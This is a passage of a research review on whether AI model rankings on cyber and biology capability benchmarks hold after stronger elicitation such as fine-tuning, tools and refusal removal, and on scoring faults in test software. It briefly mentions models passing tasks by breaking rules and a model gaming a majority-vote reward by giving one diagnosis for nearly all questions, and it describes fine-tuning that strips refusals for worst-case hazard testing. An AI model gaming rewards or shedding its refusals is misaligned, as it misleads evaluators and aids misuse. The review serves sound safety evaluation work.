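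Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and needs only one example with a known answer. In the first stage, the model trains on that example and mainly learns the expected answer format. In the second stage, it answers each of the test's own questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and is rewarded whenever an answer matches its most common one for that question. Changing the single example moved the MATH500 score by less than 1 point.

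Training on the test's own questions could inflate scores. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two were nearly the same.

The method made rankings more consistent, as ordinary fine-tuning had. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. This is a different measure from tau, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. Two benchmarks that already gave similar rankings still did.

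The study also includes reversals on the same benchmarks. In published results, models that other researchers had tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points. After equal training, the gap almost vanished, and the original beat several of the tuned versions. The evidence for any single reversal is weak because the final margins were small and the published scores came from different set-ups. One tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. Its developer had trained it on the output of a stronger model, which may have added real ability as well as familiarity.

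On a test of diagnosis from hospital case notes, the smallest Gemma 3 model rose from 21.9% to 42.3% after fine-tuning, and a medical version with four times as many parameters rose from 69.4% to 86%. The medical model still led by almost 44 points, although comparisons between some of the other models changed.

The first stage was essential on this test. When the researchers skipped it for one small model, the model learned to make its answers agree by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of them, and it scored 25%. An evaluator who saw only that score might have ranked the model low without knowing that its training had failed.

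Adapting and testing a 0.6-billion-parameter model this way took 6.6 times as long as testing it by default, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. At 6.6 times, adapting and testing three models would take about as much computing time as default runs on 20. The method could therefore help to rank a shortlist, but it would take a lot of computing time as a first screen.

Wang and Heckel's method isn't ready for cyber tests, however. It relies on a majority vote among answers, which is weak evidence that code is correct because two working programs can look completely different. Wang and Heckel also haven't tried the method on agents. Many cyber tasks have an objective check for success, which could replace the vote.

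### Predicting the order after fine-tuning

If a measurement taken before fine-tuning could predict how models rank afterwards, evaluators wouldn't need to fine-tune every model. Zeng, Hui and colleagues tested this with 50 variants of a single 1-billion-parameter model in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025). The variants differed in their training data, learning rate and training task, such as predicting the next word or filling in missing passages. They were all the same size, so size could not affect their ranking.

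The researchers fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks and checked how often various measurements correctly predicted the better model across the 1,225 pairs. One measurement was a quick score on the same tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. Comparing this score with the fine-tuned results is close to a direct test of whether a default ranking survives fine-tuning. Another measurement was perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is normally better. The researchers also trained a classifier to combine five measurements.

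| Tasks | Quick score on the same tasks | Perplexity | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 57% | 33% | 75% |
| Questions with retrieved documents | 77% | 38% | 73% |
| Questions answered from memory | 47% | 35% | 75% |

Picking at random would be right 50% of the time. The quick scores correspond to tau values of about 0.15, 0.53 and −0.07. The default ranking was therefore a fair guide for one group of tasks and almost useless for the other two.

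Two of the variants show how this happens. One, trained to predict the next word, scored 61.6% on the common-sense tasks in the quick run, while another, trained to fill in missing passages, scored 56.5%. After fine-tuning, the first scored 69.8% and the second 75.3%. The second variant's initial training had prepared it less well for answering prompts but made it a better starting point for fine-tuning.

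Zeng and colleagues deliberately created such differences in training, and commercial models may differ less in this way. Their result is best read as a warning about models of equal size, where nothing else creates a large gap. Consistent with this, the better predictors were right only about half the time for the fifth of pairs with the closest fine-tuned scores, but about 90% of the time for the fifth with the widest gaps.

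The perplexity result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that a model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its rank afterwards quite well, with an average tau of 0.78. But that average covers models of very different sizes, and larger models are usually better on both measures. It also covers only base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Tau was 0.51 for models with that training, which are most of the models that evaluators test.

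Some of these errors matter less if the ranking is used only to make a shortlist. When Zeng and colleagues ranked models with their classifier, the model that performed best after fine-tuning was always among the top seven for two groups of tasks and among the top eight for the third. They held back 20 models for testing in each run, so if the ranking covered those 20, an evaluator would still have had to fine-tune more than a third of them to be sure of including the best. They also needed the fine-tuned scores of the other 30 models to build the classifier.

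### Agents that train on their own successes

Wei and colleagues applied fine-tuning to cyber testing. They ran the open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in one scaffold on InterCode, the set of easier capture-the-flag tasks. After removing ten broken tasks, they used 54 for development and 36 for testing. The basic agent solved 58% of the test tasks on an average attempt. They then compared five ways to improve it, with a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which would cost less than $36 to rent.

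The best method had the model revise its own instructions after each failure. It solved more than 81% of the tasks, an improvement of more than 40% relative to the basic agent. Extra attempts and longer attempts also gave significant gains, and redesigning the agent's workflow gave a smaller one.

After ten rounds, the best method, in which the agent revised its instructions, left an average of 6.7 of the 36 tasks unsolved, compared with 7.0 for the agent that simply tried ten times. This difference looks small and is not much evidence that the more elaborate method is better.

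The evidence for fine-tuning is also mixed. The researchers trained the model on its 33 successful runs from the development tasks, and they report that a moderately trained version beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts they tried. But in their analysis of failures, the original model failed an average of 16.2 tasks per run, while the two trained versions failed 16.8 and 16.6. Any benefit from training was much smaller than the benefit from repeated attempts.

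Training longer also made the model's attempts more alike. The version trained longer did better on a single attempt at the development tasks but worse over many attempts. Fine-tuning could therefore move a model up a ranking based on one attempt and down a ranking based on ten. The choice of ranking matters because some real targets change after a failed attempt, so an attacker may get only one try.

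Even with a second core model, the study would have had trouble showing a rank reversal. On 36 tasks, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 8 points, so two models would have to respond very differently for a reversal to be distinguishable from chance. A proper test would require fine-tuning several open-weight models on the same capture-the-flag tasks and scoring each one before and after. The closest comparison in the cyber evidence so far is KaliBench, where a small model tuned for security lost its narrow lead over a general one once both had documentation.

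Self-training might well preserve a default ranking, because it gives the strongest model the most to learn from. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 33 of the 54 development tasks in one pass. A model that solved a tenth of them would have had only about five successful runs to train on. On Cybench, whose tasks are harder, even Qwen2.5-Coder solved fewer than three of 40 tasks in an average run. In Zhang and colleagues' method, by contrast, every model learns from the same examples, however weak it was at the start. To find models with hidden potential, an evaluator would need a shared training set like this, which could include solutions from people or stronger models.

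Wei and colleagues excluded outside help of this kind to measure the risk from the model itself. Real attackers have no reason to avoid such help, so the study may understate what they could achieve.

### Models that outsiders can't fine-tune

Outside evaluators can rarely fine-tune closed models. Developers don't release the parameters, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy by other means. Open-weight models can therefore get a form of elicitation that many closed models never receive.

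Fine-tuning only one of two models can reverse their ranking regardless of which has more potential. Suppose a closed model leads an open one by 10 points by default, and fine-tuning adds 15 points to the open model. The open model now leads by 5, but the closed model might have gained just as much from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse fewer requests, which would raise the open model's score without adding any skill.

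This matters less when the closed model's developer has already prepared it well. Wang and Heckel cite research in which further reinforcement learning on mathematics helped base models a great deal but did little for models that had already been trained that way. Leading closed models have probably had extensive training on coding and computer work, so they may have little left to gain on cyber tasks that resemble it. This argument is weaker for skills that developers have no commercial reason to teach.

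Evaluators can partly make up for missing fine-tuning by putting worked examples in the prompt, which also works with closed models. When Zhang and colleagues gave each model five examples, the average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 after fine-tuning. The examples gave a little over a third of the improvement with very little effort. Examples for agent tasks would have to be much longer, since each would show a whole series of actions, and would use up part of the model's context.

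Developers of closed models could run the same fine-tuning procedure internally and share the scores. Without those scores, an evaluator can compare all models using only the elicitation methods available for every model, and report the fine-tuned results for open models separately.

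## Biology tests

Studies of hazardous biology skills rarely rank the same models both before and after stronger elicitation. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 15 models. Most other evidence covers several models in a single set-up, one model that its developer fine-tuned, or people who could use whichever model they liked. Cyber results can't substitute for the missing comparisons, because biology tests differ in ways that affect elicitation.

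### What should change a biology ranking

Many biology tests are sets of questions that the evaluator grades against an answer key. Unlike a model attacking a test system, a model answering these questions usually gets no sign of whether its answer is right before it submits. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive. Models also seem to refuse biology requests more often than cyber requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b never refused their cyber tasks but refused an entire set of questions about biological threats.

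In theory, removing refusals should change biology rankings most. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *q* of the others right, its default score is (1 − *r*)*q*. Without refusals, it should score about *q*. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 70% of the others right scores 35%, below a model that answers everything and gets 50% right. Without refusals, the first model should score about 70%, 20 points ahead of the second.

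Many biology questions depend on facts that few people know, and a model that can search for them needs to remember less. Search should therefore help less knowledgeable models most, provided they can use it well. That would bring scores closer together and make it easier for small differences to change the rankings.

Repeated attempts should matter less in biology than in cyber, because biology answers are harder to check. Pass@n can also reward guessing on biology questions, which isn't practical for the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task. If a question asks the model to mark all the true statements in a list of five, there are 32 possible answers. One random guess is right 3% of the time, but ten independent guesses include the right answer 27% of the time.

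Larger token budgets should help least on questions that depend mainly on knowledge, as on HealthBench, where they added only 0.3 points. But biology tasks in which a model writes code or uses scientific software may respond to elicitation more like cyber tasks do, because they can give the model automatic feedback.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. Wallace and his co-authors trained one version of it to stop refusing and another to do as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3.

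The gpt-oss evaluation included four main biology tests. On the long-form questions about threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused them all. After fine-tuning, its score was above the human expert baseline of about 20% and within the margin of error of the scores of all three open-weight rivals. A ranking based on default behavior would have put gpt-oss last on this test for a reason unrelated to its knowledge.

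The rankings changed less on the other tests. On TroubleshootingBench, which covers faults in laboratory work, gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the open-weight rivals both before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on a second fault-finding test and about the same as Kimi K2 on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge.

OpenAI's o3 stayed ahead of the fine-tuned model on three of the four tests and trailed by one point on the multiple-choice test. That one-point lead is doubtful because Wallace and his co-authors tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the release version and puts o3 first on the same test.

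The comparison with the open-weight rivals was unequal because only gpt-oss received the fine-tuning. The three rivals also had no browser on the long-form questions, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. Wallace and his co-authors acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. Their results are good evidence that o3 was still ahead of a heavily elicited gpt-oss, but can't establish how the open-weight models would rank with equal elicitation.

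SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped with a slightly fairer comparison on four more tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. One of the four tests had 101 questions and another had 70. If two models each score about 25% on the 101-question test, the standard error of the difference between them is about 6 points, so a 5-point lead on that test alone could easily be chance.

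The researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the same training to reduce refusals as gpt-oss, and the two performed about equally on biology. They had expected o4-mini to do better, because OpenAI had cut back the biology material in gpt-oss's original training. This comparison ranks models after equal adaptation, but it covers only two similar models from one developer, so it is weak evidence of how often rankings change.

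### The same model on biology and cyber

Wallace and his co-authors fine-tuned gpt-oss for cyber tasks as well as biology. Fine-tuning raised scores substantially on many of the biology tests, but only slightly, and within the margin of error, on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks.

The researchers attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to the model's use of a browser. Neither helped much with cyber. The original model had no cyber refusals to remove, and even after training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. This supports the prediction that refusals and search matter most in biology, although it comes from one model whose developer had already trained it extensively to act as an agent.

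On the multiple-choice biology test, the researchers had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this voting didn't improve its score. On the professional cyber tasks, by contrast, pass@n kept rising with more attempts, and they estimated that it would reach 75% after 367 attempts per task. The two measures aren't equivalent, since pass@n counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but voting is closer to what a user could do with biology questions.

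### Question sets with and without tools

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. A model must select every true statement in a list. The leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, which makes the VCT a natural choice for a quick ranking.

Published VCT scores are hard to compare because the test has several versions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full set of 279 questions and uses the 107 that don't need images, on which experts scored 21.1%. Wallace and his co-authors used 101 text-only questions. OpenAI's model card also includes results from an earlier 350-question version, on which humans averaged 40%. If an evaluator took a model's default score from one report and its elicited score from another, the difference could come from the questions rather than the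 elicitation. Dropping the image questions could also change the ranking, because it would help models that read images poorly.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about tools in *LABBench2*, the successor to the biology test LAB-Bench. Its 1,912 tasks cover ordinary research skills, such as finding results in papers and working with DNA sequences. The researchers tested several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, first without tools and then with the tools available for each, mainly web search and code execution.

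Tools helped models a great deal to find information in papers, patents and clinical trials, but much less with specialised databases. The gains varied between models, but Laurent and his co-authors present the scores in charts and don't report how many pairs of models changed order.

Tools have been described as a "great equalizer" across models on the sequence tasks. If tools bring all the models' scores close together, a test needs many more tasks to rank the models reliably. The main group of sequence tasks has 400, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points at a score of 50%. The cloning group has only 14, which gives a standard error of 13 points, so a model could move up or down several places by chance.

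The set-up also put GPT-5.2 Pro at a disadvantage. Some tasks can supply a sequence either in the prompt or as a file, and the model's interface didn't accept the right file types. This made its scores on the file version artificially low, so switching from prompts to files could have lowered its rank even though its biology skills were the same.

The AI Security Institute has tested models on private chemistry and biology questions, with expert baselines of 48% and 38%. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models now exceed the expert baseline by up to 60% and are up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory work. These figures compare the best models with people and don't show whether elicitation changes the models' ranking.

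### DRYLAB-Bench

DRYLAB-Bench is the biology test most similar to the cyber studies that run several models in more than one scaffold. In each of its 30 tasks, a model proposes changes to a protein, and the researchers score the proposals against existing laboratory measurements. A score of 0 means the proposals are no more hazardous than the average measured change, and a score of 1 means they are one standard deviation above that average.

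Each model first answered without tools, then had up to four rounds to consult specialised biology software and revise its answer. The researchers worded each task in three ways, for a total of 90 runs per model. They kept reasoning effort low wherever the developer allowed them to set it, so even the score with tools may not be the best a model could achieve.

The average score across models rose from 0.36 to 0.48 under stronger elicitation. If refused runs are left out, 29 of the 105 pairs of models changed order (Kendall's tau = 0.45), and Claude Fable 5 replaced Kimi-K3 as the leader. However, Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 runs, so its score of 0.75 comes from only three runs. Without Claude Fable 5, 20 of the remaining 91 pairs changed order (tau = 0.56), and Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first and second both times.

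Wang, Li and their co-authors also calculated scores that count each refusal as 0. With these scores, adding tools changed the order of only 12 of the 105 pairs of models (tau = 0.77), and Kimi-K3 ranked first both with and without tools. But these rankings partly reflect how often each model refused. When models had tools, switching between the two ways of handling refusals reordered 39 pairs, more than adding the tools did.

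The simplest way to avoid this problem is to look only at the six models that answered at least 98% of the time.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Eight of the 15 model pairs changed order, so Kendall's tau is −0.07. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from second place to last, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from last to third. Kimi-K3 was first in both rankings, so an evaluator who tested only the leader would still have chosen the right model.

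Many of these reversals could be due to chance. On one task for which the researchers report results by model, the scores without tools had a standard deviation of about 0.4. If that is typical, the difference between two models' averages over 30 tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.1. None of the eight models that overtook another finished more than 0.08 ahead. The largest change in the gap between two models was 0.22, for the two DeepSeek models, which is about 1.5 standard errors of such a change if the errors are independent.

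Scores also appeared noisy in a separate run in which models revised their answers without tools. The average score barely moved, but individual models' changes ranged from −1.19 to +0.61. The researchers consider this run too noisy to measure the effect of revision alone. The most extreme changes may come from models that refused nearly everything and so had only a few scores to average.

Models with lower initial scores tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.42. Wang, Li and their co-authors think that models converge towards a ceiling set by the tools. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a model that was unlucky in the first measurement will probably appear to improve in the second. Convergence should also bring the scores closer together, but the standard deviation, leaving out Claude Fable 5, was about 0.10 both with and without tools.

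### Agents and missing scores

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three biology tasks, with ten runs per task. Every model had tools and the highest reasoning setting available. The study can't show a reversal because it had no weaker set-up for comparison, but it does show how refusals can prevent an evaluator from ranking models.

On the most sensitive of the three tasks, three models refused every run and a fourth refused more than 90%. Liu and his co-authors left refused runs out of the scores, so only four of the eight models have a usable result. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest of those four, at 0.78, but any of the other four might have scored higher.

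The models' order also differed between the other two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 came second on designing DNA fragments, with 0.96, and last on writing code for a laboratory robot, with 0.51. Its score on the robot task has a standard error of 0.14, so its last place is uncertain. Elicitation was the same for both tasks, so this difference isn't a rank reversal under stronger elicitation.

Liu and his co-authors also ran code written by one model, o4-mini, on a real robot. It worked in all three experiments, a higher success rate than in simulation. They suggest that this was because a person passed every error message back to the model, whereas in simulation it didn't always check its own work. Three experiments are very few, but the result suggests that models do better on some biology tasks when a scaffold gives them feedback. A scaffold that made every model check its code might help models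 that usually skip this step more than models that already do it.

Developers could use helpful-only versions of their models to fill the gaps that refusals leave, but they don't always publish enough to compare rankings. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only the highest score. This is a sensible way to estimate the most one model can do, but measuring reversals requires separate default and elicited scores for that model and its competitors.

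### Trials with people

Trials with human participants could show whether question sets rank models by how much they help people. Two trials published in 2026 measured the effect of access to AI, but neither compared different models.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience computer-based tasks. Some could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Participants could switch between models and compare their answers, so the results can't be separated into a score for each model.

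The trial does show that a model's own score is an unreliable guide to how well people do with it.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | – | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 41% (average) | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25% | 49% | 33% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42% | 61% | – |
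| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 28% | 21% (best) | – |

On the molecular biology test, models alone scored almost twice as high as novices using them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices outscored the best model, though some novices had found questions from that test online.

Novices who consult several models have to choose among their answers, much as best-of-n does. Of the participants with access to models, 83% tried to verify answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. They often failed to make the most of the models' answers, which fits the expectation that extra attempts help less when they are hard to check. A slightly weaker model that explains its answers clearly might therefore help novices more than the highest-scoring one, but nobody has tested this by giving different groups different models.

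*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the other trial, which took place in a laboratory and randomly assigned novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. All the participants with access to AI formed a single group, so the design can't rank models either. AISI has also run laboratory studies and found that novices can succeed at difficult tasks with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

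A laboratory trial that ranked models would have to be very large. If 20% of novices succeeded with one model and 30% with another, the trial would need about 290 people per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 156 hours each, as in the eight-week trial, that is about 45,000 hours of laboratory sessions per model. Evaluators will therefore have to keep ranking models on question sets and computer-based tasks, without knowing whether the order would hold in a laboratory.

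## Reversals caused by scoring faults, refusals and cheating

Refusals left several models in the biology studies without a usable score. A model's score can also differ from its ability because the test software loses or misreads correct answers, or because the model passes a task by breaking its rules. If a model changes rank when an evaluator corrects one of these problems, the quick ranking was wrong, but not because the model had hidden ability. The correction can also take much less work than stronger elicitation, since reading a few dozen transcripts may be enough to find a scoring fault.

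### Faults in cybersecurity question sets

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity question sets. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four open-weight models tuned for security. The researchers looked for anything in the test software that could change a score even if the model stayed the same, and found 15 kinds of fault. Every question set had at least two.

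They then reran all ten models with software that handled prompts, length limits and scoring consistently. Nine moved at least three places on at least one question set.

They measured the agreement between the old and new rankings with Spearman's rho, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. If *d* is the number of places a model moves and there are *n* models,

rho = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

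Squaring the changes in rank makes rho more sensitive than tau to a few large changes. On MMLU-CS, the computer security part of a widely used knowledge test, the squared changes add up to 242, so rho is 1 − 1,452/990, or −0.47.

| Question set | Rho | Original leader | Leader after standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | Primus-Nemotron | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (tied with Gemma-4) |
| SecEval | 0.03 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
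| AthenaBench | 0.42 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

On MMLU-CS, 29 of the 45 pairs of models changed order, and on CyberMetric, nine did. The leader stayed the same on seven of the eight question sets, so an evaluator who only wanted to know which model to test first would usually have chosen correctly, even from a ranking that was badly wrong further down.

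The choice of questions doesn't explain the large moves. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, each of the 35 moves of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They didn't repeat the runs, so they can't say how much the ranking would vary between two runs of the same set-up.

The new ranking may not be the true one. Primus-Nemotron, a security model, fell from 87% to 76% on MMLU-CS and from first place to eighth, but the standardised set-up may suit it less well than the original did. Berriche and colleagues describe their software as a tool for finding faults and accept that other choices would be defensible.

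Their evidence also comes only from questions with written answers. Capture-the-flag answers are harder to misread, but those tasks have length limits and stop rules too, and such limits and rules caused the two most striking failures in the audit.

### Two runs that failed

RedSage-Bench's software stops a model's output at the first line break. This works for models that start with their answer, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software cut it off before it answered, and it got 0%. When Berriche and colleagues let it finish and removed the reasoning before scoring, it got 85.9%.

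GPT-5.4 had a different problem on SecEval, where the software limits each answer to five tokens. The service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The software saved the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to be correct, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

These two cases affect the published rank changes less than one might expect, because Berriche and colleagues used the repaired scores in their "original" rankings. With its raw score of 0.3%, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first on SecEval, and rho would be −0.52 instead of 0.03. The original SecEval leader would have been Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished seventh. With its raw score of 0%, Qwen3.6 would have risen from last place to third on RedSage-Bench, and rho would be 0.39 instead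 of 0.71.

Failures this extreme are easy to notice, because few evaluators would believe that GPT-5.4 knows less about security than a model with 8 billion parameters. A moderate error is more likely to go unnoticed in a quick run. Gemma-4 scored 59% on MMLU-CS in the original set-up, a plausible result for a middling model, and 90% after standardisation.

### Repairing a test and eliciting more

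Raising GPT-5.4's limit from five tokens to 16 added 81 points, more than any scaffold or token budget in the studies of elicitation. This gain is not evidence of how GPT-5.4 responds to better elicitation, because the model could already answer the questions and the old limit prevented it from doing so. Elicitation gets a model to produce better answers than it gave in a working test.

Some changes are hard to classify as either repair or elicitation. CyberMetric's released software makes a model choose the most likely next token every time, while the accompanying paper specifies some randomness. Primus-Merged, another security model, scored 17.2% with the software's setting and 57.2% with the paper's, mainly because it followed the required answer format more often under the paper's setting. An evaluator could call the switch a repair, because it restores the published settings, or elicitation,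 because the model produced different text.

The same problem arises with prompts. On one AthenaBench task, Berriche and colleagues compared a plain prompt, one with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. One model's scores differed by as much as 40 points between prompts, although the median difference was 7. Better prompts can improve a model's answers, but the scoring software read only the last line of each response, so a model would lose marks if it identified the right techniques in its reasoning but left some off that line.

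Under METR's 2024 guidelines, elicitation includes fixing spurious failures as well as real ones. That is sensible for measuring what one model can do, but it helps to separate the two in the dispute over default rankings. Someone who argues that models respond differently to elicitation can't use GPT-5.4's 81 points as evidence. A defender of default rankings can't dismiss the case either, because a fault like this could go unnoticed in a quick run.

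The documentation for these tests often leaves unclear how to run them. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings, including the prompt format and the length limit, for each of the eight question sets. For 44 of the 72 combinations, the documentation either gave no value or contradicted the released software. Two careful evaluators could therefore run the same quick test in different ways and rank the models differently.

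### The same answers under different scoring rules

Scoring the same answers under two rules isolates the effect of scoring. RedSage-Bench has a strict rule that accepts only the correct letter and a looser one that also accepts any answer beginning with that letter. Primus-Merged tends to give the letter and then keep writing, so it scored 0.3% under the strict rule and 80.0% under the looser one. RedSage-Qwen3 rose from 10.8% to 86.0% for a similar reason.

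Six of the 45 pairs of models changed order between the two rules, including the top two models, and one pair became a tie. GPT-5.4 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.2 points under the strict rule and trailed it by 0.6 points under the looser one.

Large changes in scores don't always reorder models. In one CTI-Bench task, models must name the group behind an attack, and its more generous scoring rule also gives credit for naming a related group. Applying that rule to the same answers raised scores by as much as 30 points, but it reversed the order of only one pair of models and broke one tie.

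A scoring rule can also produce absurd results by excluding answers that the software can't parse. On a task about the causes of vulnerabilities, Gemma-4 gave 1,000 responses, of which the software could parse two. Both were correct. The released rule divides correct answers by parsed ones, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 responses gives 0.2%. After standardisation, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. The same responses could therefore have wrongly put Gemma-4 at either the top or the bottom of the ranking.

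Errors in the answer key penalise models that know the right answer. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on the same answer, but the key marked it wrong. An automated check of 998 of these questions against authoritative sources found 238 errors in the key, about 0.5% of all the questions. But the flagged questions were concentrated in AthenaBench and SecEval, and the method would miss errors on which the models disagreed.

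### How one common factor can coexist with unstable ranks

Berriche and colleagues also report a result that seems to support default rankings. A single component explained 95.25% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way. GPT-5.4 also never moved more than one place, although this is true only with its repaired SecEval score.

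The 95.25% figure may be weaker support than it looks. The analysed table had a row for each task and a column for each model, with the columns on a common scale. With that layout, the main component could largely reflect that the same tasks are hard for all models. After standardisation, every model scored below 10% on one task and above 80% on another. Differences that large between tasks would create a dominant component even if the models' order varied from task to task.

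Ranks could still be unstable even if one general ability explains 95% of the variance in models' scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100. Effects specific to the set-up then account for the remaining variance of 5. If these effects are independent, their standard deviation is about 2.2 points for each model and 3.2 points for the difference between two models. If they are also normally distributed, the chance that a given set-up puts two models in the wrong order depends on how far apart the models are.

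| True difference in ability | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 38% |
| 2 points | 26% |
| 5 points | 6% |
| 10 points | Under 0.1% |

About 10% of all model pairs would change order between two such set-ups, and most of those would be models ranked close together. A common factor shows that an evaluator can tell strong models from weak ones, but it gives little help in choosing between two that are nearly equal.

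On SecEval, six of the ten models scored between 69.7% and 74.2% after standardisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 6.2 points and fell five places into this crowded group. Primus-Merged gained 49 points but fell one place, because it was still below the group and another model had overtaken it.

### A scaffold that lost the answer options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four sets of questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The questions measure safety behaviour rather than hazardous skill, but the study is useful here because Gringras traced an apparent scaffold effect to a fault in how the scaffold passed on the questions.

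Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. Two changed the average score by less than 1 point. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model and has a final copy combine the replies. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split the questions up. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had recognisable options at the start, but no copy received more than five of those with the options still included. The copies therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final copy had to turn their replies into a choice. Because of this, these results alone don't show that delegation makes models less safe.

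In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options, and the average score usually changed by 5 to 20 points. On general knowledge questions, which are closer to a test of skill, models scored 9.2 points higher with the options. Part of these differences may come from the scoring, because the two formats need different scoring methods.

In an earlier forum post on the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported that restoring the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the drop. The lost options seem to explain much, but perhaps not all, of the drop. The same fault could affect a biology test in which models select true statements from a list. If a scaffold dropped the list, the question would be almost impossible for the copies to answer, and models that cope better with missing information would move up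 the ranking.

The average also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus 4.6 stayed ahead because it had started with a 38-point lead, but a relative change of this size, 35.6 points, would reverse the order of most pairs of models.

Gringras also found a programming error that would have created a false 48-point gap on one question set. The scores had looked normal, and he noticed the error only when he compared them with the models' responses.

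### Refusals

A refusal is real behaviour, so counting it as a failure isn't a scoring fault if the evaluator wants to know what an ordinary user would get. It is a poor measure of skill, however. Suppose model A would solve a share *q*<sub>A</sub> of tasks if it attempted them all, and model B would solve a smaller share, *q*<sub>B</sub>. If B never refuses, A falls behind once it refuses more than

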